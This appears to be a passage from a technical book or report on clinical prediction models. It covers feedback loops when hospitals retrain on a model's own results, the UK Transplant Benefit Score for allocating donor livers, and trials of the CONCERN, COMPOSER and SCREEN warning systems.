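A calibration check would have revealed the problem at the cancer centre, since the model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive and only 20% did. Suppose a model is calibrated on the old records, and a hospital then uses it to decide which patients to treat. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that the model stays calibrated if and only if, for each kind of patient, either the treatment is the same as before or the treatment has no effect on the predicted outcome.

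They conclude that a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions. This goes a little too far, because the theorem concerns only the outcome that the model predicts. If the centre had withdrawn radiotherapy from patients with slow-growing tumours, survival would have stayed at 60% and the model would have stayed calibrated, but those patients would have avoided the side effects. The proof also assumes that the model has only two possible predictions, one for each kind of patient. In a larger model, benefit to some patients could cancel out harm to others with the same predicted risk, leaving the calibration unchanged.

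A model's calibration after deployment does not prove whether it helps or harms patients. If fewer patients die than the model predicted, it may be because staff acted on its warnings.

### Retraining on the model's own results

Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 patients a year for a certain infection, and 100 of them have test results that indicate danger. Without a particular treatment, 40 of those 100 die; with it, 10 die. Another 45 die among the remaining 900 patients. In the first year, there is no model and nobody gets the treatment. In the second year, a model trained on the first year's records correctly estimates that the 100 patients have a 40% risk of death without the treatment, and doctors treat them. Total deaths fall from 85 to 55. However, the model's AUROC is 0.70 on the first year's records and only 0.54 on the second year's, and 30 of the 40 deaths it predicted among the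 100 patients do not happen.

A hospital that looked only at these scores might switch off a model that saves 30 lives a year. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this kind of success could explain low scores like those of the Epic sepsis model at Michigan, but it is unlikely to explain much there. Counting prevented cases would raise the model's sensitivity from 33% to 60% only if its alerts had prevented about 1,700 cases of sepsis, twice as many as they correctly flagged.

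The hospital might also retrain the model on recent data, as many experts recommend when a model's performance drops. In this example, doctors treat anyone whose predicted risk is at least 20%.

| Year | Training data | Predicted risk for the 100 patients | Treated? | Deaths among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No model | – | No | 40 |
| 2 | Year 1 | 40% | Yes | 10 |
| 3 | Year 2 | 10% | No | 40 |
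| 4 | Year 3 | 40% | Yes | 10 |

In year 3 the model rates the dangerous test results as fairly safe, as the pneumonia models did with asthma. Training on all earlier years only postpones the failure to year 5, when the average recorded risk drops to 17.5%. Real doctors would not follow the model so strictly, and some would keep treating these patients whatever it predicted. But the more doctors rely on the model, the closer the hospital gets to this pattern.

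### Ways to break the loop

Developers can train a model to predict what would happen under a stated treatment, such as the risk of death if the patient goes home with antibiotics. To do this, they need to estimate how patients who were treated differently would have fared. Suppose a hospital sent home 5% of its patients with asthma and pneumonia. One method counts each of these patients 20 times to represent the whole group. This works only if the method can use the records to adjust for every difference between the patients sent home and the others that affects survival. But the doctor probably sent home those who looked well, and the records may not describe how a patient looked. If the hospital sent nobody home, the method cannot be used at all.

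Van Amsterdam and colleagues say that such methods need either large randomised trials with detailed patient data or ordinary records in which no unrecorded factor affects both treatment and outcome. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) uses similar weights to estimate a model's error at a new hospital when earlier decisions determined which patients' outcomes were recorded. On the eICU data, its estimates were closer to the true error than those of methods that corrected for only the missing outcomes or only the change of hospital. Ulichney and Coston acknowledge that the data cannot confirm the assumption about unrecorded factors.

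A simpler approach is to give less weight in retraining to outcomes that the model influenced. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes this for decisions to stop treatment, and acknowledges that this leaves less data to learn from. It also suggests learning from patients whom doctors treated despite a poor predicted outcome. Those patients may have had a better chance than the model's data indicated, which could be one reason doctors treated them.

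The hospital could instead hold out a random group of patients whose doctors never see the prediction, and retrain the model only on them. Because the group is random, the hospital doesn't have to assume anything about unrecorded factors, but these patients go without a warning that might save them. In the infection example, holding out a tenth of patients means that 10 of the 100 high-risk patients go untreated each year, and about three more die than if doctors had seen the warnings. Ten patients are also too few for a useful estimate. If four of them die, the 95% confidence interval for the risk runs from about 12% to 74%. A larger group would give a better estimate, but more patients would die. Withholding predictions is easier to defend while nobody knows whether the model helps than after a trial has shown that it does.

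Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing whether a model helps by randomly giving some caregivers access to it and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. Such a trial would have shown that the radiotherapy policy was harmful, but only because more patients would have died when their doctors used the model. The result also applies only to the version tested and the way doctors used it, so a hospital that retrains its model every year cannot assume that the result still holds.

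## The score that allocates donor livers in the United Kingdom

In the United Kingdom, a formula called the Transplant Benefit Score determines who gets the first offer of most livers from donors with confirmed brain-stem death. NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), the public body that runs organ donation, introduced it in March 2018. The score ranks the waiting patients instead of applying a decision threshold as a sepsis alert does, and the patient at the top gets the offer. A mistake that moves one patient up the ranking therefore moves others down. The UK list had 781 patients at the end of March 2025, according to NHSBT.

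The score is a regression model, far simpler than the neural networks that read chest X-rays. It predicts death, an outcome that is hard to record wrongly. Critics object mainly to the choice to predict how much life a transplant adds within the next five years.

### Two predictions and a subtraction

Before 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT) offered livers to transplant centres by geographic zone, and each centre chose among its own patients by estimated need. A working group looked for a rule that would lead to the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from registration (NHSBT, *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation*, 2025). In 2014 it recommended ranking patients by benefit. Statisticians fitted two models to the national registry, one for survival on the list and one for survival after a transplant (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, *Transplant benefit-based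 offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, 2024). They then simulated which patients in a separate group of registrations would have received livers under each prediction alone and under the two combined.

For each liver, a computer calculates a score for every eligible patient from 16 facts about the patient and six about the donor. The patient facts include age, type of liver disease, kidney support, fluid in the abdomen, and blood tests such as bilirubin and sodium. For patients with liver cancer, they also include the number and size of the tumours. The donor facts include age, cause of death and diabetes.

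Each model starts from a baseline curve S₀(t), the share of reference patients still alive at time t, and adjusts it:

S(t) = S₀(t)^r, where r = exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …).

The x's are the patient's and donor's characteristics and the b's are their weights. If 80% of reference patients are alive after a year, a patient with r = 2 has a 64% chance (0.8²) of being alive then. The area under the survival curve up to five years is the time the patient can expect to live within that period. The score is the area with this liver minus the area without a transplant. Someone expected to live 4.2 of the next five years with the liver and 2.6 without a transplant has a score of 1.6 years.

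The score applies only after a liver has been offered to more urgent groups, such as patients with sudden liver failure. The computer then picks one of two lists at random. It has a 90% chance of picking the list ranked by score, which covers most patients with chronic liver disease or liver cancer, and a 10% chance of picking a list ranked by waiting time, which is for patients with "variant syndromes" such as unbearable itching. Surgeons can decline any offer. Livers from donors who died after their circulation stopped go to a transplant centre, which chooses the patient itself.

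NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, suggests that the score decides who receives roughly a third of the livers transplanted from deceased donors. In the period it covers, surgeons carried out 6,623 such transplants, 2,389 of them with livers offered to named patients in score order.

### What happens after year five

Suppose a 25-year-old and a 60-year-old are waiting for the same liver. Without a transplant, the younger patient's death rate is 10% a year and the older patient's is 30%. A transplant would lower these rates to 3% and 7%. The example keeps the rates constant for simplicity, although real death rates rise with age and are highest soon after surgery.

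The 25-year-old can expect to live 3.9 of the next five years without the liver and 4.6 with it, a gain of 0.7 years. The 60-year-old can expect to live 2.6 years without it and 4.2 with it, a gain of 1.6 years, and so ranks first. Even if the operation guaranteed that the 25-year-old would survive all five years, the gain would be only 1.1 years. The score excludes any benefit after year five, which is when the 25-year-old would gain most from a transplant.

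The order depends on which quantity NHSBT chooses to rank by:

| Quantity | 25-year-old | 60-year-old | First in line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of death within a year without a transplant | 10% | 26% | 60-year-old |
| Chance of surviving five years after a transplant | 86% | 70% | 25-year-old |
| Years gained within five years | 0.7 | 1.6 | 60-year-old |
| Years gained within ten years | 2.3 | 4.0 | 60-year-old |
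| Years gained over a lifetime | 23 | 11 | 25-year-old |

Doubling the horizon does not change the order. With these death rates, the younger patient overtakes the older one only at a horizon of about 25 years.

The lifetime figure is also not enough to show that the 25-year-old should go first, because another liver may become available later. If the patient who missed the first liver gets one after a year, the two patients live a combined 45.4 years on average when the 60-year-old goes first and 44.8 when the 25-year-old does, because the older patient is less likely to survive the wait. If no second liver comes, the totals are 24.3 and 36.7 years respectively. Putting the 60-year-old first gives the higher total if the wait is shorter than about four years. The score ranks patients for one liver at a time and includes no prediction of how long the person passed over will wait.

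### Younger patients

Of the adults who joined the list in 2023/24, 61% had a transplant within a year. Complaints have come from the patients with the longest waits. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient organisations responded to an official review of the scheme. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease typically diagnosed in a person's twenties or thirties.

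One patient, aged 39 at transplant, had waited more than three years and by the second year could do little except nap on the sofa. Another, aged 27 at transplant, had planned a way to die if life on the list got any worse. A third, aged 46, waited two years with an itch that made sleep almost impossible. These accounts show how much waiting can harm people who survive it, which a score based only on survival leaves out. They are weaker evidence about how the score treats age, because the charities chose the accounts and give no transplant dates, and the patient with the itch was on the variant list, which ranks patients by waiting time.

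Attia, Webb and colleagues studied how age affects the score in a 2024 paper in *The Lancet Healthy Longevity*. They modelled the score's predictions using data from one UK transplant unit and compared age groups at different levels of illness, measured with UKELD, a score for the severity of liver disease. PSC Support quotes them as finding that the transplant score predicted more benefit for older patients, even those not ill enough to qualify for the list, than for many younger patients with a UKELD above 60, which the researchers class as high urgency.

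This weakens one defence of the score, that a young patient who is passed over will rise in the ranking as the disease gets worse. The study calculated the score's predictions but did not track patients' outcomes, so it cannot show how many young people died because of their rank.

Part of the age effect must be real, since older people with liver failure tend to die sooner. Another part could come from treatment distorting the records, as it did for pneumonia patients with asthma. The model estimates survival without a transplant from patients still waiting for one. If centres before 2018 tended to pick young patients for transplant who were sicker than their records showed, the model will overestimate how long severely ill young people can live without a transplant, and their scores will be too low.

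### Patients with liver cancer

Patients with liver cancer have separate models, so their place in the ranking depends on whether the two sets of models predict survival on the same scale. If the cancer model overestimated survival without a transplant by half a year for all of them, a patient who would gain 1.6 years from a transplant would score 1.1 and rank below every patient without cancer who would gain between 1.1 and 1.6 years. A test of discrimination among the cancer patients would not detect this error, and a calibration check could detect it only in patients who did not receive a transplant.

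Something did go wrong for these patients, but the published documents do not establish that this was the cause. In 2020, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a paper for NHS Blood and Transplant's liver advisory group, recorded the monitoring committee's concern about how many offers patients with liver cancer were getting. The score still used models from 2014. In a 2023 letter to *The Lancet*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues called the algorithm's output "implausible" and called for transparency. NHSBT adjusted the score, but in April 2025 the patient organisations were still asking whether the change had worked.

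The ninety-month figures are not enough to answer them. Only four of the 69 patients who had received 11 or more offers had liver cancer, although patients with liver cancer make up 18% of adult registrations. But people with that many offers are unusual, because their surgeons kept declining the livers they were offered, and the count combines years before and after the adjustment.

### Did fewer people die waiting?

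NHS Blood and Transplant's main argument for the scheme is that it saves lives. Allen and colleagues, several of whom work there, found that deaths on the waiting list fell in the first two years. The organisation has since followed 6,238 adult registrations for a year each. Depending on the year of registration, 6% to 12% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within one year, compared with 10% to 11% before the scheme. Within two years, 9% to 14% had died or become too ill, compared with 12% to 14% before the scheme. Survival one year after a transplant did not change significantly.

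Results in the best years after the change were clearly better than before, but those in the worst year were not. The pandemic disrupted transplants in between, which may explain some of the bad results. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the score from that of the other big change in March 2018, when NHSBT began offering these livers nationally instead of by zone. A national list ranked by need might have prevented as many deaths or more. Attia, Webb and colleagues acknowledge that death rates became more equal across age groups after the change, as livers went to older patients instead of younger ones. If older patients had been dying on the list more often than younger ones, the scheme corrected a disadvantage that had been hard to see when each centre made its own decisions.

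Any rule for allocating scarce organs will disadvantage someone. Earlier UK guidelines by the Birmingham physician James Neuberger start from the premise that organs must be rationed and that equity, justice, utility and benefit compete. The patient organisations accept that the scheme was never meant to equalise waiting times. Because rationing is unavoidable, losing out is not in itself a good objection to the scheme. But the need to ration does not justify choosing a five-year horizon, because a ten-year or lifetime horizon would also ration organs and would disadvantage different patients.

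### Which faults could better data correct?

If the score predicted every patient's survival perfectly, it would correct the errors that patients with liver cancer, and young people whose risk without a transplant is underestimated, can now complain about in their predicted survival. The 25-year-old in the example would still come second, because the example already assumes that every death rate is correct and the ranking results from a decision about which years to count.

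Some prediction errors are easy to correct. The score uses each patient's latest blood tests, so a centre that sends them late can leave a deteriorating patient too low on the list. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Compliance with Sequential Data Collection Submission* therefore reminds centres that they must report accurately and regularly. Refitting old models to data from recent patients also helps. Errors in predicted survival without a transplant are harder to correct, because additional records of transplanted patients do not show how long those patients would have lived without one.

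How far ahead the score should predict depends on both data and values. According to PSC Support, NHSBT chose five years because it had no follow-up data beyond that at the time. It now has longer follow-up, so it could predict further ahead. But a prediction for a 25-year-old's whole life would extrapolate over decades in which treatment will change, and somebody must still decide whether a year of life in the distant future counts as much as next year.

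Whether quality of life should count is also a value judgement. If NHSBT decides that relieving years of exhaustion or itching should count, it needs a way to measure them before careful data collection can help. Reserving 10% of livers for variant syndromes also depends on a value judgement. NHSBT set that share to match the syndromes' proportion of registrations, which is easy to calculate, but counting registrations cannot establish that livers should be divided in proportion to them.

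### The review and the current rules

NHSBT has changed the score several times without changing its target. It updated the weights and baseline curves in October 2022, more than four years after the launch. In May 2023, after discussion in the monitoring committee, it set the weight for being a hospital inpatient to zero in the non-cancer models, even though the factor was statistically significant. The committee's work also matters for software faults. In September 2019, an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes introduced an untested change to the liver scheme, which for eight days altered how many patients appeared in the ranking.

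The official review recommended broader changes, according to PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to a draft from September 2025. The score would be simpler and based on need, with measures of quality of life and clinical factors beyond UKELD, and would no longer use age as an unadjusted variable. Certain diagnoses would get standard extra points, and the separate list for variant syndromes would be removed. Patients would be able to appeal, and there would be a tool for calculating scores.

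A score based on need would predict something different, but that alone would not help the 25-year-old in the example, who is less likely than the other patient to die within a year. PSC Support accepts such a score only if it includes factors besides the risk of death. It also points out that adjustments agreed more than five years earlier had still not been made.

Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the committee had finished its review and that Ian Rowe, a co-author of the age study, and Lisa Mumford would lead the implementation. The allocation policy that took effect on 3 October 2025 still ranks patients by the Transplant Benefit Score, and NHS Blood and Transplant's patient selection policy, which took effect on 17 March 2026, still refers to that allocation policy. PSC Support wants centres to keep choosing who receives livers from circulatory-death donors until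 a new score has been shown to be fair, because some centres have used these livers to help patients left waiting under the current score.

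## Two early-warning systems tested on hospital patients

Researchers at Columbia University and the University of California San Diego each tested a hospital warning system and reported fewer deaths. Columbia's system, CONCERN, warns that a patient is getting worse from any cause. The researchers introduced it on some wards first and compared them with the rest. NHS Blood and Transplant had no such comparison group for its liver score, because it introduced the score across the whole United Kingdom at once. The San Diego researchers tested their sepsis model, COMPOSER, by comparing patients before and after its launch.

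### What a blood test at three in the morning reveals

Hospitals usually collect routine blood samples in the early morning, so the results are ready for doctors' rounds three or four hours later. A sample taken at another hour often means someone was worried, as the review *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* explains.

In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) measured how well the ordering and timing of laboratory tests predict survival. They examined 272 common tests in all 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals over one year. For 233 of the tests (86%), a doctor's order alone, without the result, was associated with the patient's chance of survival. They compared timing with results for 174 tests, and for 118 of these the timing predicted survival more accurately.

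CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses) applies the same idea to nurses. In UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*, Gleason, a nurse researcher who was not part of the team, lists some of the habits the model looks for. A worried nurse takes vital signs more often than usual, or in the middle of the night when staff try to let patients sleep, and gives more of the drugs prescribed "as needed". Each hour the model turns such patterns into a green, yellow or red rating in the patient's chart.

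Epic's first sepsis model also reflected clinicians' suspicions, but it mostly alerted the doctors who already had them, whereas CONCERN alerts other people to a nurse's worry. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*, which sets out the idea behind CONCERN, notes that colleagues rarely read what nurses write in the record, although a nurse's concern is a valid reason to intervene before the patient's vital signs change.

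Ordinary data cleaning can destroy this information. For example, nurses might check two patients at midnight and four o'clock, but also check one of them at one, two and three, with every reading normal. If a researcher keeps one reading per four hours to even out the timing, the two records become identical. If the researcher instead fills the gaps with hourly estimates, both patients seem to have had hourly checks. Some traces may survive. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* reports that its prediction model could still partly detect the pattern of testing after a program had filled the gaps. It is safer to save the number and times of the measurements as separate columns before cleaning the data.

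Dropping patients with sparse records causes a different problem, because it skews the sample towards sicker patients, who tend to have fuller records. In *Hidden in plain sight* (2014), Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues found that surgical patients in a severely ill category had laboratory results on five times as many days as healthy patients.

The drawback of using recording habits is that they vary from place to place. Gleason points out that charting differs between hospitals, units and even nurses on the same unit, and that a nurse on a hectic shift may enter readings long after taking them. If a ward changed its routine checks from every four hours to every two, all its patients might appear to be at higher risk. If it bought monitors that record vital signs automatically, extra readings would no longer be a sign that someone had chosen to take them. A model like CONCERN therefore needs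 to be tested again whenever charting rules change, even if the patients and their diseases stay the same.

### The CONCERN trial

The trial ran for a year in 74 hospital units across two American health systems. The researchers randomly assigned whole units, so either all the staff on a unit had the ratings or none did. According to *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%* in Becker's Hospital Review, about half of the 60,893 hospital encounters involved the system.

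In units with CONCERN, 0.55% of patients died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in the others, according to NEJM Journal Watch. That is a difference of one death per 250 admissions. The adjusted hazard ratio, which compares the rates of death at each moment among patients still in hospital, was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.78), according to Liu's summary of the trial.

The effect on length of stay was smaller than first reported. The original paper gave a ratio of 0.91 (0.90 to 0.93), a reduction of about 9%. A later correction, cited in *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026), changed the ratio to 0.96 (0.93 to 0.99), a reduction of about 4%.

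Intervals need particular care when researchers randomise units, because patients on the same unit share staff, habits and types of illness. The usual correction divides the number of patients by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the average number of patients per unit and ρ measures how alike patients on one unit are. With 823 encounters per unit and a ρ of only 0.01, the trial's 60,893 encounters carry as much information as about 6,600 independent ones. With that few, a difference between 0.55% and 0.95% could just about arise by chance. With a ρ of 0.001, they are worth about 33,000 and chance is a poor explanation. Intensive care units and ordinary wards took part in the same trial and have very different death rates, so the result depends on how well the analysis allowed for differences between units.

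Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports that transfers to intensive care rose by roughly 25%. The trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, had listed fewer unexpected transfers as one of the goals, so on this measure the result was the opposite of what the developers intended. Yin and colleagues note that a transfer can mean either that a patient collapsed or that staff recognised the danger in time. The lower death rate favours the second explanation. If intensive care saved these patients, a hospital whose intensive care beds are always full should expect less benefit from the system.

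A one-third reduction in deaths is also surprisingly large for a coloured rating that nobody had to open or acknowledge. The figure covers only deaths in hospital, so discharging dying patients to a hospice earlier would lower it without saving anyone. The developers ran the trial, in two health systems. The trial is still the best evidence that any model in these chapters has helped patients, and a second one elsewhere would be more useful than further tests of CONCERN's accuracy.

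### A model that can decline to answer

In *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) describe COMPOSER, a neural network that predicts sepsis 4 to 48 hours before clinicians suspect it. Before it makes a prediction, a separate step checks whether the patient resembles those in the training data, which is the kind of check Pias and colleagues suggested. If the patient doesn't, the software returns "indeterminate".

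The check uses conformal prediction. In a small example, developers set aside nine past patients with sepsis whose data were not used in training. The software gives each patient a score for how unusual they are, such as the average distance between the patient's data and those of the most similar training patients with sepsis. From lowest to highest, the scores are 0.8, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6, 1.9, 2.2, 2.4, 3.0 and 4.1.

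A tenth patient arrives with a score of 2.7. Two of the earlier patients scored higher, so three of the ten, counting the new one, are at least this strange, and the new patient's p-value is 3/10. With a score of 5.2, the new patient would have been the strangest of the ten and had a p-value of 1/10. The developers choose a limit, say 0.1, and the software rejects anyone whose p-value is at or below it. It would therefore accept the new patient with a score of 2.7 but not with a score of 5.2.

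It then repeats the comparison with past patients who did not have sepsis. In the simplest version, a patient who fits neither group gets no prediction.

If the new patient has sepsis, the chance of wrongly rejecting them is guaranteed to be 1 in 10, however good or bad the neural network is. The guarantee requires the new patient to be exchangeable with the nine earlier ones, which means that the order of the patients carries no information, as when all ten are random draws from the same population. Each of the ten is then equally likely to be the strangest.

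Dataset shift breaks that assumption. At a hospital with different monitors, 40% of patients with sepsis might score above 4.1, so the software would reject 40% of them instead of 10%. Staff would at least notice the extra rejections. But if a new treatment halved the risk for patients whose data looked the same as before, the strangeness scores would not change. The software would accept everyone, and staff would not notice that its predictions were wrong.

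Even without a shift, the guarantee holds only on average across patients. The software could reject nearly every transplant patient with sepsis and still reject only 10% of all patients with sepsis. The guarantee also doesn't cover the predictions for patients the software accepts. COMPOSER's developers carefully selected the past patients used for comparison, partly by limiting how much data could be missing, rather than choosing them at random, so the textbook guarantee may not hold exactly even at the hospital where they built the software.

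Shashikumar and colleagues tested the model on records from intensive care units and emergency departments in two health systems. The model withheld about 20% of its predictions for patients without sepsis and 8% for those with it. Only about 1% of patients with sepsis received no predictions in the hours before onset.

In the second system's intensive care units, COMPOSER raised 85% fewer false alarms per hour than a simpler neural network without the check. Its positive predictive value was only slightly higher, at 24.3% compared with 23.0%, so about three in four alerts would be wrong with either model. The two measures were presumably calculated on different bases. If they counted the same alarms, true alarms would also have fallen by 84%, which is inconsistent with tests that held sensitivity at 80%.

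It is also unclear what staff should do with an "indeterminate" result. The developers admit this and suggest that some of these results could prompt an extra blood test. The share of indeterminate results may be more useful to whoever maintains the software, because a rise from 20% to 35% in a month would mean that something about the patients or the data feed had changed.

### Before and after in San Diego

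COMPOSER went live in two San Diego emergency departments in December 2022. When it predicted sepsis, it alerted the nurse, who decided whether to call a doctor. It sent about 235 alerts a month, fewer than two per nurse. Nurses answered more than half of the alerts by saying they would notify a doctor immediately.

In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 705 days before the model's launch with 1,152 from the 145 days after it. Mortality was 10.3% before and 9.5% after, an unadjusted reduction of 0.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a rise of about 1 point to a fall of nearly 3.

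The published reduction is 1.9 percentage points (0.3 to 3.5), or 22 lives. It is larger than the observed fall because the team compared the 9.5% who died with the 11.4% that a statistical model predicted would have died without COMPOSER. The model was fitted to the earlier period and adjusted for season, trends and the patients' condition. More than half of the reported benefit therefore comes from a predicted rise in deaths that did not happen. The prediction may be right, since the period after the launch was mostly winter, but nobody can check it because both departments in the study used the alert.

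As with Epic's second version, the alerts may also have prompted cultures and antibiotics that made more patients meet the definition of sepsis. The departments recorded 7.2 patients with sepsis per day before the launch and 7.9 per day after it, an increase of 11%. At the old rate, they would have recorded about 1,042 patients after the launch instead of 1,152. If the extra 110 were mild cases that doctors would otherwise not have tested, and all survived, mortality among the remaining 1,042 would be 10.5% (109 deaths). That is within the forecast's interval of 9.8% to 13.0%, so the benefit would no longer be statistically significant.

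The patients' typical organ failure scores and lactate levels at the onset of sepsis were the same in both periods, which is evidence against this explanation. Winter infections or busier departments could also account for the increase. Reporting deaths among everyone who came to the emergency department would have settled the question, because an alert cannot change how many people come.

The share of patients who received all the recommended early tests and treatments was 53.4%, compared with a forecast of 48.4%, and it rose at both hospitals. Deaths fell significantly only at the hospital that mainly serves poorer patients.

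Boussina and colleagues also found that patients got antibiotics sooner when the nurse promised to call a doctor. In their example, an 80-year-old man would be expected to wait 7.7 hours if the nurse promised to call and 14.5 hours if the nurse suspected no infection. This is weak evidence about the alert's effect, because nurses call doctors about patients who look ill, and doctors treat such patients sooner anyway. A study of another sepsis system, TREWS, has the same weakness, though Boussina's team call it compelling. The study found fewer deaths among patients whose alert a clinician had confirmed.

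The team acknowledge that they did not look for harms such as unnecessary antibiotics in patients without sepsis, and that five months is too short to know whether staff will keep responding. Later work has used the model without testing the alert again. *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups* (2025) used COMPOSER's scores to classify patients at several hospitals as having probable or possible sepsis. None of the 28 randomised trials in Yin and colleagues' review, who looked for new reports until July 2026, tested COMPOSER.

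### What randomising wards rules out

The wards with CONCERN and those without it went through the same winter, staff shortages and changes in national guidelines, so none of these can explain a difference between them. Unlike the researchers in San Diego, the CONCERN researchers did not have to think of each such factor and adjust for it.

Without randomisation, a comparison hospital can still help separate a tool's effect from other changes. *Digital innovation in healthcare* examined sepsis screening tools at three English hospital trusts and used a fourth trust, which had no such tool, as a control. This helps account for events such as a bad flu season, which would affect all four trusts. But trusts choose when to introduce a tool, often as part of a wider effort to improve, so those other improvements could also affect the results. The fourth trust also installed a new electronic record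 system during the study, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

Staff can also undo randomisation by moving patients between beds. A system called CoMET displays a patient's risk, calculated from continuous heart monitoring, on a screen. *Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2021) set out a plan for a randomised trial of the system. When the results of a CoMET trial appeared in 2026, Yin and colleagues judged them to be at high risk of bias. Clinicians had tended to move patients who seemed sicker into beds with the display, and the researchers stopped counting patients who changed beds. A display that staff trusted could look harmful in such a trial, because staff would move the patients most likely to die into beds that had it.

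### A simple alert on 45 wards

COMPOSER uses a neural network and a conformal check. SCREEN, a trial in five Saudi hospitals, tested a simpler alert based on qSOFA, a score that a nurse could work out by hand. The score gives one point each for fast breathing, low blood pressure and altered consciousness.

The trial had a stepped-wedge design, in which every ward gets the alerts, starting at a randomly assigned time. *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* describes how the researchers divided 45 wards into nine groups of five. No ward saw the alerts during the first two-month period. One more group began seeing them in each later period, until every ward had them in the last. In the sixth period, for example, the researchers could compare 25 wards with alerts to 20 without.

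In such a trial, the number of wards with the alert grows over time, so anything else that changes over time can look like an effect of the alert. The analysis has to adjust for calendar time, which was harder than usual in SCREEN because some wards became COVID-19 wards partway through.

Fewer patients died in hospital within 90 days when the alerts were on. Yin and colleagues combined SCREEN with one much smaller trial of a rule-based alert and estimated an odds ratio for death of 0.86. Most of the data behind that estimate must come from SCREEN. The interval is wide, from 0.53 to 1.41, because two trials provide little evidence of how rule-based alerts differ from one another. Critical Care Reviews warns that even a real reduction in deaths has to be weighed against complications from antibiotics and the work that false alarms create.

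The review's two trials of prediction models on ordinary wards, CoMET and one from 2014, gave a combined odds ratio for death of 1.22 (0.61 to 2.31). For continuous monitoring of vital signs, a category that includes a 2026 trial in surgical patients, the odds ratio was 0.70 (0.36 to 1.29). No type of system clearly reduced deaths or transfers to intensive care, and the reviewers rate their confidence in every comparison as very low. They left CONCERN out of these averages because it included both intensive care and ordinary wards.

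Nobody has randomised wards between the simple alert and the complicated ones, so these results cannot show that the simple alert is better. Developers also have no trial evidence that added complexity brings a benefit. SCREEN's rule costs almost nothing to run and does not need retraining, so it is the obvious baseline for a new model to beat.

### Running the model in silence

Before showing alerts to staff, a hospital can run the model on live patients with its output hidden. Staff treat everyone as usual, and the hospital later compares the hidden alerts with what happened to the patients. Dutta and colleagues tested Epic's second version this way.

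Old records cannot replace a silent run, because they have usually been tidied. In a silent run, the model receives late laboratory results, readings from misplaced probes and unfinished notes as they arrive. Nobody acts on its predictions, so they cannot cause the outcomes they predict. A month of alerts at San Diego's rate would be enough to estimate a positive predictive value of 20% to within about 5 percentage points. For COMPOSER, the hospital should also count the indeterminate results and read those patients' charts.

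In SCREEN, the wards that had not yet switched over to the alerts served as the control. The software still calculated every alert there but showed it to nobody. The researchers knew which patients had triggered one, so they could compare how staff treated such patients with and without a warning. Most ward patients never trigger an alert and cannot benefit from it, so comparing only those who do makes any effect much easier to detect.

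Staff don't see the alerts during a silent run, so a hospital cannot learn from it whether staff will respond to them or whether patients will live longer. If reviewers find that the hidden alerts were right about patients whom staff had missed, the hospital also has to consider whether to keep hiding them. It should decide in advance how long the silent run will last and what finding would end it early.

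### Does every model need a trial?

The main argument for requiring trials is that an accurate model may still not help patients. An accurate alert can go to someone who is too busy to act on it, or prompt treatment that does more harm than good. The commentary *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems* observes that few models reach randomised trials and even fewer of those meaningfully benefit patients. CONCERN also showed that a large trial can be quick, because the deaths and discharges it counted were already in the hospitals' records.

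The main argument against a randomised trial is that it would need too many patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sepsis mortality from 10% to 9%, a trial needs about 27,000 patients with sepsis, and more if it randomises wards rather than individual patients. San Diego's two departments would take ten years to see that many, and by then the version tested would probably be long out of use. The result also might not hold at other hospitals, especially if the model depends on how nurses fill in charts. And if the model works, some patients it could have saved would die while the hospital waited for the result.

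These objections are stronger against requiring a separate trial for every hospital and every update than against requiring one good trial of each new kind of system. That trial would cover the model, how it shows its warnings and what staff are supposed to do about them. After that, a silent run and regular checks are probably enough for an update that flags mostly the same patients. A new version that flags very different patients, or interrupts doctors instead of displaying a colour, is in effect a new treatment and needs a new trial.

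The need for a trial also depends on the possible harm. An alert that prompts a nurse to check a patient can waste time and lead to needless antibiotics. A model used to decide which patients not to treat can cause deaths, and these may not show up in its own records, as the radiotherapy example showed. Such a model should be tested in a trial even if that takes several hospitals and several years. A hospital group rarely turns on ordinary alerts in 40 wards on the same day, so it can randomize the order, run the alerts silently on the wards still waiting, and have a stepped-wedge trial for little more than the cost of the analysis.

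## A safety case for a sepsis treatment system

A trial can show whether a model helps patients, but someone must first judge the model safe enough to try on them. This is harder when the model recommends drug doses, because a wrong dose can injure a patient within minutes. Engineers who build reactors and aircraft also cannot wait for accidents to find out whether a design is safe, so in several industries they must write a safety case.

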